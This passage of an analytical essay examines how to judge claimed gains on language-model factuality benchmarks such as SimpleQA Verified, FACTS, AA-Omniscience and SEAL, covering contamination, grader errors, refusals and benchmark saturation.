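The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. Li designed the Incompressible Knowledge Probes to make this relatively easy. They cover facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as the year a particular museum opened. Most of the harder questions come from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists' publications. Li sorts the questions into difficulty tiers using six models of increasing capability. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't.

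Li says the same procedure can produce a new set about different people and places in a few hours of computing. The original set may need replacing, since the paper announces its release but also says it should remain private. A model that has only memorised the old questions should do worse on the new ones, while a model that has learned many obscure facts should do about as well on both sets.

The comparison works only if both sets are equally difficult and equally free of flawed questions. About 12% of Li's Wikidata questions in the three hardest tiers used ambiguous names, such as "Putnam" in a question about when it was founded. When Li looked for new types of obscure fact, between a third and almost half of the candidates failed a check against other web sources. Suppose the old set has no flawed questions, but the grader rejects every answer to 12% of the new questions. A model that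 correctly answers half of the sound questions in each set will score 50% on the old set and 44% on the new one, and the evaluator may wrongly suspect contamination.

A model whose training ended before the old questions became public can serve as a control. It can't have memorised them, so any drop in its score on the new questions must come from other differences between the sets or from chance.

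| Model | Old questions | New questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before publication | 45% | 41% | 4 points |
| Suspected of contamination | 60% | 50% | 10 points |

In this invented example, the suspected model loses six points more than the control. With 1,000 questions in each set, this difference would fall just short of statistical significance if the four scores were independent. But both models answer the same questions, so the comparison should be more precise.

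Evaluators can also ask about facts closely related to those in the benchmark. A model that learned about the Rosenblatt Award from a list of winners should know the winners for other years about as well as the 2010 winner. If it knows only the 2010 winner, it may have learned the answer from the benchmark. If a model repeats an error that appears in SimpleQA's reference answers but not in SimpleQA's sources, it has probably seen those reference answers.

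The FACTS suite could offer a similar check, because half of its 2,104 recall questions are public and half are private. But Cheng and colleagues average the scores on the two halves in their main results table. Publishing the scores separately would show whether a model does better on the public half. With 1,052 questions in each half, a gap of more than about four points would be statistically significant, but smaller effects from leaked questions would probably go unnoticed.

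Evaluators can also use model size to identify implausible gains. On Li's questions, scores rose by 15.9 points for every tenfold increase in size, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. A five-point gain is therefore about what doubling a model's size would produce. If a new version is no bigger but gains 15 points, evaluators should check whether the cause is search, a different reasoning setting, more guessing or contamination. This is only a rough guide, because models of the same size can easily differ by eight points and most companies don't disclose their models' sizes.

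### From short recall to other tasks

Even a real gain in recall may apply only to certain kinds of fact. Li found that the founding years of journals were easier for models to recall than the journals' prominence would predict, and those of towns and villages were much harder. This is probably because citations keep repeating information about journals, while a town's founding date may appear only in the history section of its Wikipedia article. A developer could therefore raise a score by training on more bibliographies without doing much to help someone asking about local history. Reporting results by topic helps reveal such uneven gains. In Jackson and colleagues' results, three companies each had a model that led in at least one of the six subject areas.

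Besides recall, search and grounding, the FACTS suite tests answers to questions about images. The image test checks whether a response includes the essential facts and whether it contradicts any known fact. For a photograph of a Mexican locomotive, one model recognised the train but gave the wrong year for its introduction, so it failed both checks. GPT-5 contradicted the facts less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but left out essential facts more often, and Gemini scored slightly higher. A higher score on this test can therefore come from more complete answers rather than fewer false ones.

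The suite's overall score, the average of its four test scores, rose from 62.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 68.8% for Gemini 3 Pro, although only two of the four improved. Google's announcement says that errors fell by 55% in search and 35% in recall, but its text doesn't mention that the grounding score fell.

Cheng and colleagues' results include four pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model from the same family. These pairs give some idea of whether changes in recall carry over. The table shows the change in each score, in points.

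| Models compared | Recall | Search | Grounding | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro | +13.2 | +19.9 | −5.2 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | −12.6 | −15.3 | −19.6 | −2.3 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus and 4.5 Opus | −2.6 | +8.2 | +7.3 | +6.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | +8.6 | +8.2 | +5.7 | +2.5 |

Recall moved in the same direction as search in three pairs and as grounding in two. The change in recall between the Opus models is small enough to be due to chance. Only the newer Sonnet model is listed as a "Thinking" version, so the reasoning setting may account for some of that pair's gain.

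Across the 15 models in the table, recall scores have a correlation of 0.50 with search scores and 0.33 with grounding scores. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation with search falls to 0.27. This is weak evidence that better recall goes with better search, and even weaker evidence that one causes the other. Refusals may also hide part of the relationship. The overall score is based on accuracy, so a model gets no credit for declining a recall question, but it has less reason to decline when it can search.

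Recall could plausibly help with search. Jackson and colleagues note that a model has to understand acronyms and context to write good queries. When documents are supplied, though, extra knowledge could be a disadvantage, because the model may add true facts that the documents don't contain. That might explain some of Gemini 3 Pro's lower grounding score. Google could test this by checking how many of the unsupported claims were true.

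The suite doesn't test long answers from memory, such as biographies, so its results can't show whether better short answers lead to better long ones. An evaluator could test this by asking both versions of a model for the same facts in short and long answers, for example by asking for the birth years of several chemists and, separately, for their biographies. If the new version gets more birth years right in the short answers but not in the biographies, the improvement hasn't carried over to long answers.

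## Applying the criteria to benchmarks and claims of progress

Someone reading a release note can check the five premises faster by starting with what the developer has already published. Checking in that order involves six questions, because the fourth premise, that the gain has no other cause, covers both test settings and leaked benchmark questions.

1. Did both models take the same test under the same conditions? The reader needs the tool access, reasoning setting, prompt and version of the test, plus each model's number of correct, wrong and declined answers.
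2. Is the gain larger than chance would produce? This takes the two scores and the number of questions.
3. Is the new score clear of the ceiling that faulty questions create? This takes the residual error rate, with its uncertainty interval.
4. Could the grader have produced the gain? The reader needs the shares of right answers it rejects and wrong answers it accepts, separately for each model.
5. Could the new model have seen the questions? Its scores on public and private questions, or on old and new ones, help to answer this.
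6. Does the gain appear on other questions? This takes a score on a test that somebody else wrote, and on the task that users care about.

The first three questions take a few minutes with a calculator, and a bad result on any of them usually makes the rest unnecessary. Developers rarely publish the numbers needed to answer the last three, but readers can still calculate how large an effect would have to be to explain the gain, and judge whether an effect that size is plausible.

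### Gemini on SimpleQA Verified

In December 2025, Google DeepMind reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified had risen from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. The gain of 17.6 points is more than eight standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The new model failed 28% of the questions, far more than the share likely to be faulty.

The announcement's text doesn't give refusal counts, grading errors or a residual error rate. The table shows how many points each could have added under pessimistic assumptions.

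| Possible cause | Points it could add |
|---|---|
| Chance (95% margin) | 4.2 |
| Answering questions the old model declined | 1.1 |
| Matching more of the faulty reference answers | 2.3 |
| Uneven grading | 6.1 |
| Total | 13.7 |

The effect in the second row is small because Gemini 2.5 Pro already answered 98.9% of the questions when Haas and colleagues tested it. The third row assumes that 3.6% of the questions are still faulty, and that the new model matched the reference answers on all of them, while the old model matched 35%. The fourth assumes that the grader rejected a tenth of the old model's right answers and none of the new model's. Even if all four effects had favoured the new model, about four points of real gain would remain.

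Search and contamination could each have a larger effect. If the new model remembered no more than the old one, it would have needed to search on about 40% of the questions to score 72.1%, or to have memorised the answers to about 39% of the questions its predecessor got wrong. Either is possible. The questions are public, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, suspects that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct was trained on them.

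Google's other evidence doesn't settle the matter. On its FACTS suite, errors fell by 55% in search and 35% in recall, and both gains are at least nine standard errors. But Google built SimpleQA Verified, the FACTS suite and both models, and it owns Kaggle, which keeps the private FACTS questions and runs the tests. If the 13.2-point gain in recall had come entirely from leaked questions, the score on the public half would have risen by about 26 points and the score on the private half would not have risen at all. Separate scores for the two halves would therefore show whether leaks explain the whole gain.

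### What independent tests add

Epoch's runs are the most direct check because they use the same 1,000 questions and Google's grading instructions, though Epoch reports plain accuracy instead of F1. In August 2026 Epoch also changed the prompt because refusals were distorting the scores. When the prompt contained only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2%. Epoch then tried nine additional instructions on 12 models and chose one describing the test as a guessing game with no penalty for a wrong answer. Among the models it retested, the average refusal rate fell from 15% to under 1%.

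Epoch retired the scores it had measured without the instruction, so anyone using its results to check the Gemini claim should take both scores from runs that included it. The instruction should make little difference to the scores of the Gemini models, which rarely decline to answer, but any difference between Haiku's old and new scores would come mostly from adding the instruction.

A second check is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark made by Artificial Analysis. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, previously the most accurate model, and so at least 14 points more accurate than its own predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contamination is unlikely to explain the gain, because the benchmark came out in the same month as the model.

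The tests differ in difficulty, so log-odds are a fairer way to compare the gains. Log-odds rose by 0.77 on SimpleQA Verified, 0.63 on the FACTS recall test and at least 0.57 on AA-Omniscience, taking Grok 4's accuracy of 39% as the upper limit for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gains of roughly the same size on three question sets, one of them from outside Google, are good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro recalls more short facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

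Gemini 3 Pro gives fewer false answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it knows more, but it still usually guesses when it doesn't know. It scored 13 on the AA-Omniscience index, which deducts a point for each wrong answer. At an accuracy of about 53%, that score implies about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions, or 85% of the questions it failed to get right. The same rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro was above 84%, since Artificial Analysis put it at more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's 28%. The improvement is therefore not evidence of greater caution. Google's claim also doesn't extend to grounding, where the score fell.

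### DeepSeek with a search tool

In 2025, DeepSeek reported scores of 96.8% for V3.1-Terminus and 97.1% for V3.2-Exp on the original SimpleQA. The V3.2-Exp release page lists both under "Agentic Tool Use", separately from the tests without tools. These scores measure how well a model finds an answer on the web and reports it. Ranking them against GPT-4o's 38.2%, which OpenAI measured without search, compares different tasks.

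The test also can't distinguish the two models. V3.2-Exp's gain of 0.3 points is about 13 questions out of 4,326, and the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.0. V3.2-Exp was an experiment with a way of processing long texts that takes less computation, and DeepSeek matched its training to that of V3.1-Terminus to see whether quality suffered. The company doesn't claim an improvement. It describes the results as "on par", which these scores support. But a model that looks up its answers could lose some of its memory without losing many points, so the result is weak evidence about recall.

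Faulty questions make a further gain hard to interpret. V3.2-Exp got about 125 questions wrong, and OpenAI estimates that 3% of the questions, or about 130, are faulty. If the model matched none of the faulty reference answers, nearly all its marked errors would come from faulty questions. If it matched 35% of them, about 84 of the 125 errors would come from faulty questions and about 41 would be its own. Someone could check the 125 questions to find out how many errors are the model's own, which would take much less work than writing a new benchmark.

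The high score is weak evidence about the fault rate. If 12% of the questions were faulty, as in the subset that Haas and colleagues checked, a model would have to match at least three-quarters of the faulty reference answers to score 97.1%. A search agent might match them more often than a model working from memory, because it can find the web pages that the question writers used.

DeepSeek reports a larger gain for the earlier step from V3.1 to V3.1-Terminus, from 93.4% to 96.8%, which is more than seven standard errors. But the company changed the search agent's instructions and tools at the same time, so the language model's share of the gain is unknown.

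Models with search have little room left to improve on SimpleQA compared with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. The scores in the first row come from NVIDIA's page for V3.1, which lists both tests under "Search Agent".

| Model | SimpleQA with search | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 92.3% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.4% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 96.8% | 38.5% |
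| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.1% | 40.1% |

Between the first two models, the BrowseComp score more than tripled, while the SimpleQA score rose by 1.1 points, barely more than its margin of error. The difference between the last two models is too small to distinguish from chance on either test. However, a model that searches better could still score noticeably higher on BrowseComp, while SimpleQA scores have almost no room left to rise.

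### Where the main benchmarks stand

The table lists recent published scores for the main tests. The fourth column shows the smallest gap between two models' scores that would exceed the 95% margin of error if the scores were independent. A paired comparison would usually need a smaller gap.

| Test and tools | Questions | Recent score | Gap needed, in points | Error rate given with the scores | What a further gain would show |
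|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, with search | 4,326 | 97.1%, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (2025) | 0.7 | None; OpenAI's estimate is about 3% | Almost nothing until somebody checks the remaining errors |
| SimpleQA Verified, no tools | 1,000 | 72.1%, Gemini 3 Pro (December 2025) | 3.9 | None | Better recall, if settings and refusals match |
| FACTS recall, no tools | 2,104 | 76.4%, Gemini 3 Pro (December 2025) | 2.6 | None | Better recall, if the private half also improves |
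| FACTS search, same search tool for all | 1,884 | About 84%, Gemini 3 Pro (December 2025) | 2.3 | None | Better searching |
| FACTS overall, mixed | 3,513 public, plus private | 68.8%, Gemini 3 Pro (December 2025) | Under 2 | None | Little without the four separate scores |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 accuracy, no tools | 3,000 | 68%, Claude Fable 5.1 (November 2026) | 2.4 | None | More knowledge or more guessing |
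| AA-Omniscience v1.1 net score, no tools | 3,000 | 54, Gemini 4 Carbon (November 2026) | About 4 | None | More knowledge or more caution |

The SimpleQA Verified and FACTS scores are a year old and predate models such as Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, so those tests probably have less headroom left than the table shows. The missing error rates will matter more as scores rise. Whether 1% or 4% of SimpleQA Verified's questions are faulty makes little difference at a score of 72%, but at 95%, faulty questions could account for anything from a fifth to four-fifths of the marked errors.

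The newest results, from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, show why one number isn't enough. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which implies 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and gave false answers to only 11% of the questions it didn't get right, which implies that it answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Fable therefore gave about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, and 17 more wrong ones. Fable would have a higher net score than Carbon if the benchmark deducted less than about half a point for each wrong answer.

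Gemini 4 Argon isn't among the top three on net score despite its 4% hallucination rate, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis now uses accuracy and hallucination rate as separate components of its general Intelligence Index and gives accuracy twice the weight.

When the company launched v1.1 in October 2026, it compared scores on the public and private questions across 86 models. Net scores on the public questions were 0.2 points lower on average, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.991. This is some evidence against widespread training on the public questions, which would have raised the public scores. The average could still hide one or two contaminated models, so any model suspected of contamination needs its own comparison of public and private scores.

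In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the graders of AA-Omniscience and two other tests with a newer model, which it chose for its agreement with human judgment. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7. Those scores combine several tests, so the effect on AA-Omniscience alone could have been larger.

### Keeping, repairing or retiring a test

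The answers marked wrong for the best models are a better guide to whether to drop a benchmark than a high score alone. If an auditor finds that most are real mistakes, the benchmark can still measure improvement and is worth keeping. If most were marked wrong because of false reference answers or a bad grader, the benchmark needs repair. Once the leading models correctly answer nearly every question on a benchmark without these faults, it can no longer rank them, although it may still separate smaller models.

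Artificial Analysis repaired AA-Omniscience by removing questions that had become too easy, which cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000 and lowered most models' scores. As with SimpleQA Verified, removing easy questions makes the headroom more visible, but it doesn't by itself separate the leading models any better, and it can raise the proportion of faulty questions. The smaller set is also cheaper to run.

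The repair also means that scores on the new version can't be compared directly with earlier results. On the old version, Artificial Analysis listed a top accuracy of 57%, for GPT-5.5. Fable's 68% on the new version is 11 points higher, but the real difference is probably larger because the new questions are harder. The company could measure it by running GPT-5.5 on the new set.

One example from outside factuality is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which companies had competed for years. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It concluded that the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the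 AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

The 59.4% is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set, not counting any flaws in the unaudited tasks. Contamination is a stronger reason to retire a benchmark than faulty answers are, because programmers could rewrite the tests, but that wouldn't remove the tasks from the models' training data.

Epoch AI repaired FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The update included *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, published in June 2026. This tier, the hardest, now has 43 problems, down from 50. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on it and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

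Repairing the tier was worthwhile even though it could then rank the best models for only about three months. Before the corrections, a plateau might have come from wrong answers in the key. Afterwards, Epoch could say with more confidence that the models had run out of problems to solve. A cleaned SimpleQA would let search agents reach a similar endpoint. On the current version they are stuck near 97%, and nobody can tell why from the score.

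### The case for keeping saturated tests

Vendrow and colleagues object to the usual practice of dropping a benchmark once scores level off. They say developers adopt a test when models score below 50%, lose interest when scores reach 90% to 95%, and blame the remaining errors on bad questions. Developers then have little incentive to make models fully reliable on anything, because they move on before the last errors disappear.

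The cleaned "platinum" benchmarks by Vendrow and colleagues gave some support to this argument. One question describes someone who stirs coffee with a pen, which was a bad idea "because it got full of ink", and asks what got full of ink. Most of the models tested in early 2025, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, failed to choose the coffee. Few people would expect this of models that could solve competition mathematics. The researchers therefore distinguish the hardest tasks a model can sometimes do from the hardest it can do without error, and want separate tests for each.

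The cycle of benchmarks saturating and being replaced may have sped up since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* observes that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. Retiring a test can make sense when the aim is to compare leading models. VentureBeat reports that Artificial Analysis replaced several popular tests in its Intelligence Index because they no longer separated the best models, and top scores on the new version started at 50 or below. But a user who wants to know whether to trust a chatbot with routine questions learns little from a noisy 95% on an old test or a 50% on a new one.

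Keeping an old test for this purpose is difficult, though. A model that makes no mistakes on the 274 clean questions from GSM8K could still have an error rate of up to 1.4%, the upper limit of the Wilson interval. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,800 clean questions without a mistake. Old questions are also more likely to be in the training data, so a perfect score may show only that the model has memorised them. A lasting reliability test would need a supply of new questions as well as a clean answer key.

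A reliability test of recall would also need different questions. SimpleQA consists of questions about obscure facts, and no user needs a model to remember all of them. A reliability test could instead use facts that any leading model should know, such as capital cities and the dates of major wars, and require every answer to be right. For obscure facts, the key measure is how often the model is wrong when it chooses to answer.

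### SEAL and finer comparisons of old answers

In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose keeping a saturated benchmark's questions and changing how the models' responses are compared. If eight models all solve a problem, they get the same accuracy score, but some of the solutions may be clearer or more robust than others.

For each problem, a language model (GPT-5.5 in the experiments) first sorts the eight responses into rough tiers, which determine the pairings in a knockout tournament. In each match, GPT-5.5 votes on a fixed list of qualities, and a program computes the winner from the votes. After close matches, GPT-5.5 adds more specific criteria for later rounds. In one programming task, a vague item about handling details of the specification became checks such as whether the code rejects 3.0 when the task calls for an integer. The results of all the tournaments combine into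 one ranking.

Chen and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks for coding, school mathematics, general knowledge and tool use. As a standard, they had GPT-5.5 compare every possible pair of responses. SEAL's rankings correlated with that standard at 0.83 to 1.00 and had the same winner every time, with about 12 calls to GPT-5.5 per problem instead of 28. The rankings also changed little when the researchers used about half of the problems.

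These results show that SEAL obtains GPT-5.5's judgments more efficiently, but not that those judgments are correct. GPT-5.5 judged both the tournament and the standard, so any bias it has would raise their agreement. Some of the models it judged were also made by OpenAI. On the school mathematics problems, the ranking by accuracy had a correlation of −0.57 with the full comparison. Chance could produce that figure with eight nearly tied models, but the result doesn't support the idea that the judge measures accuracy more finely.

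The savings are less striking when SEAL is compared with simpler methods. On the coding benchmark, scoring each response separately agreed with the standard as well as SEAL did (0.95) and cost about $17 instead of $59. On school mathematics, SEAL reached 0.83 against 0.81 for separate scoring, a difference equivalent to swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking.

SEAL adds little to a test of short facts. If two models both name Michio Sugeno as the winner of the 2010 Rosenblatt Award, neither answer is better. When responses are longer, a judge could compare the extra claims, but SEAL's judging prompt contains no reference answer or source. The judge, GPT-5.5, would have to check the claims from memory, and a model more accurate than GPT-5.5 could lose a match because its correct claims were judged false. SEAL's fixed list of judging criteria for general knowledge also includes helpfulness,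 safety and style, so a model could rise in the ranking without stating more facts correctly.
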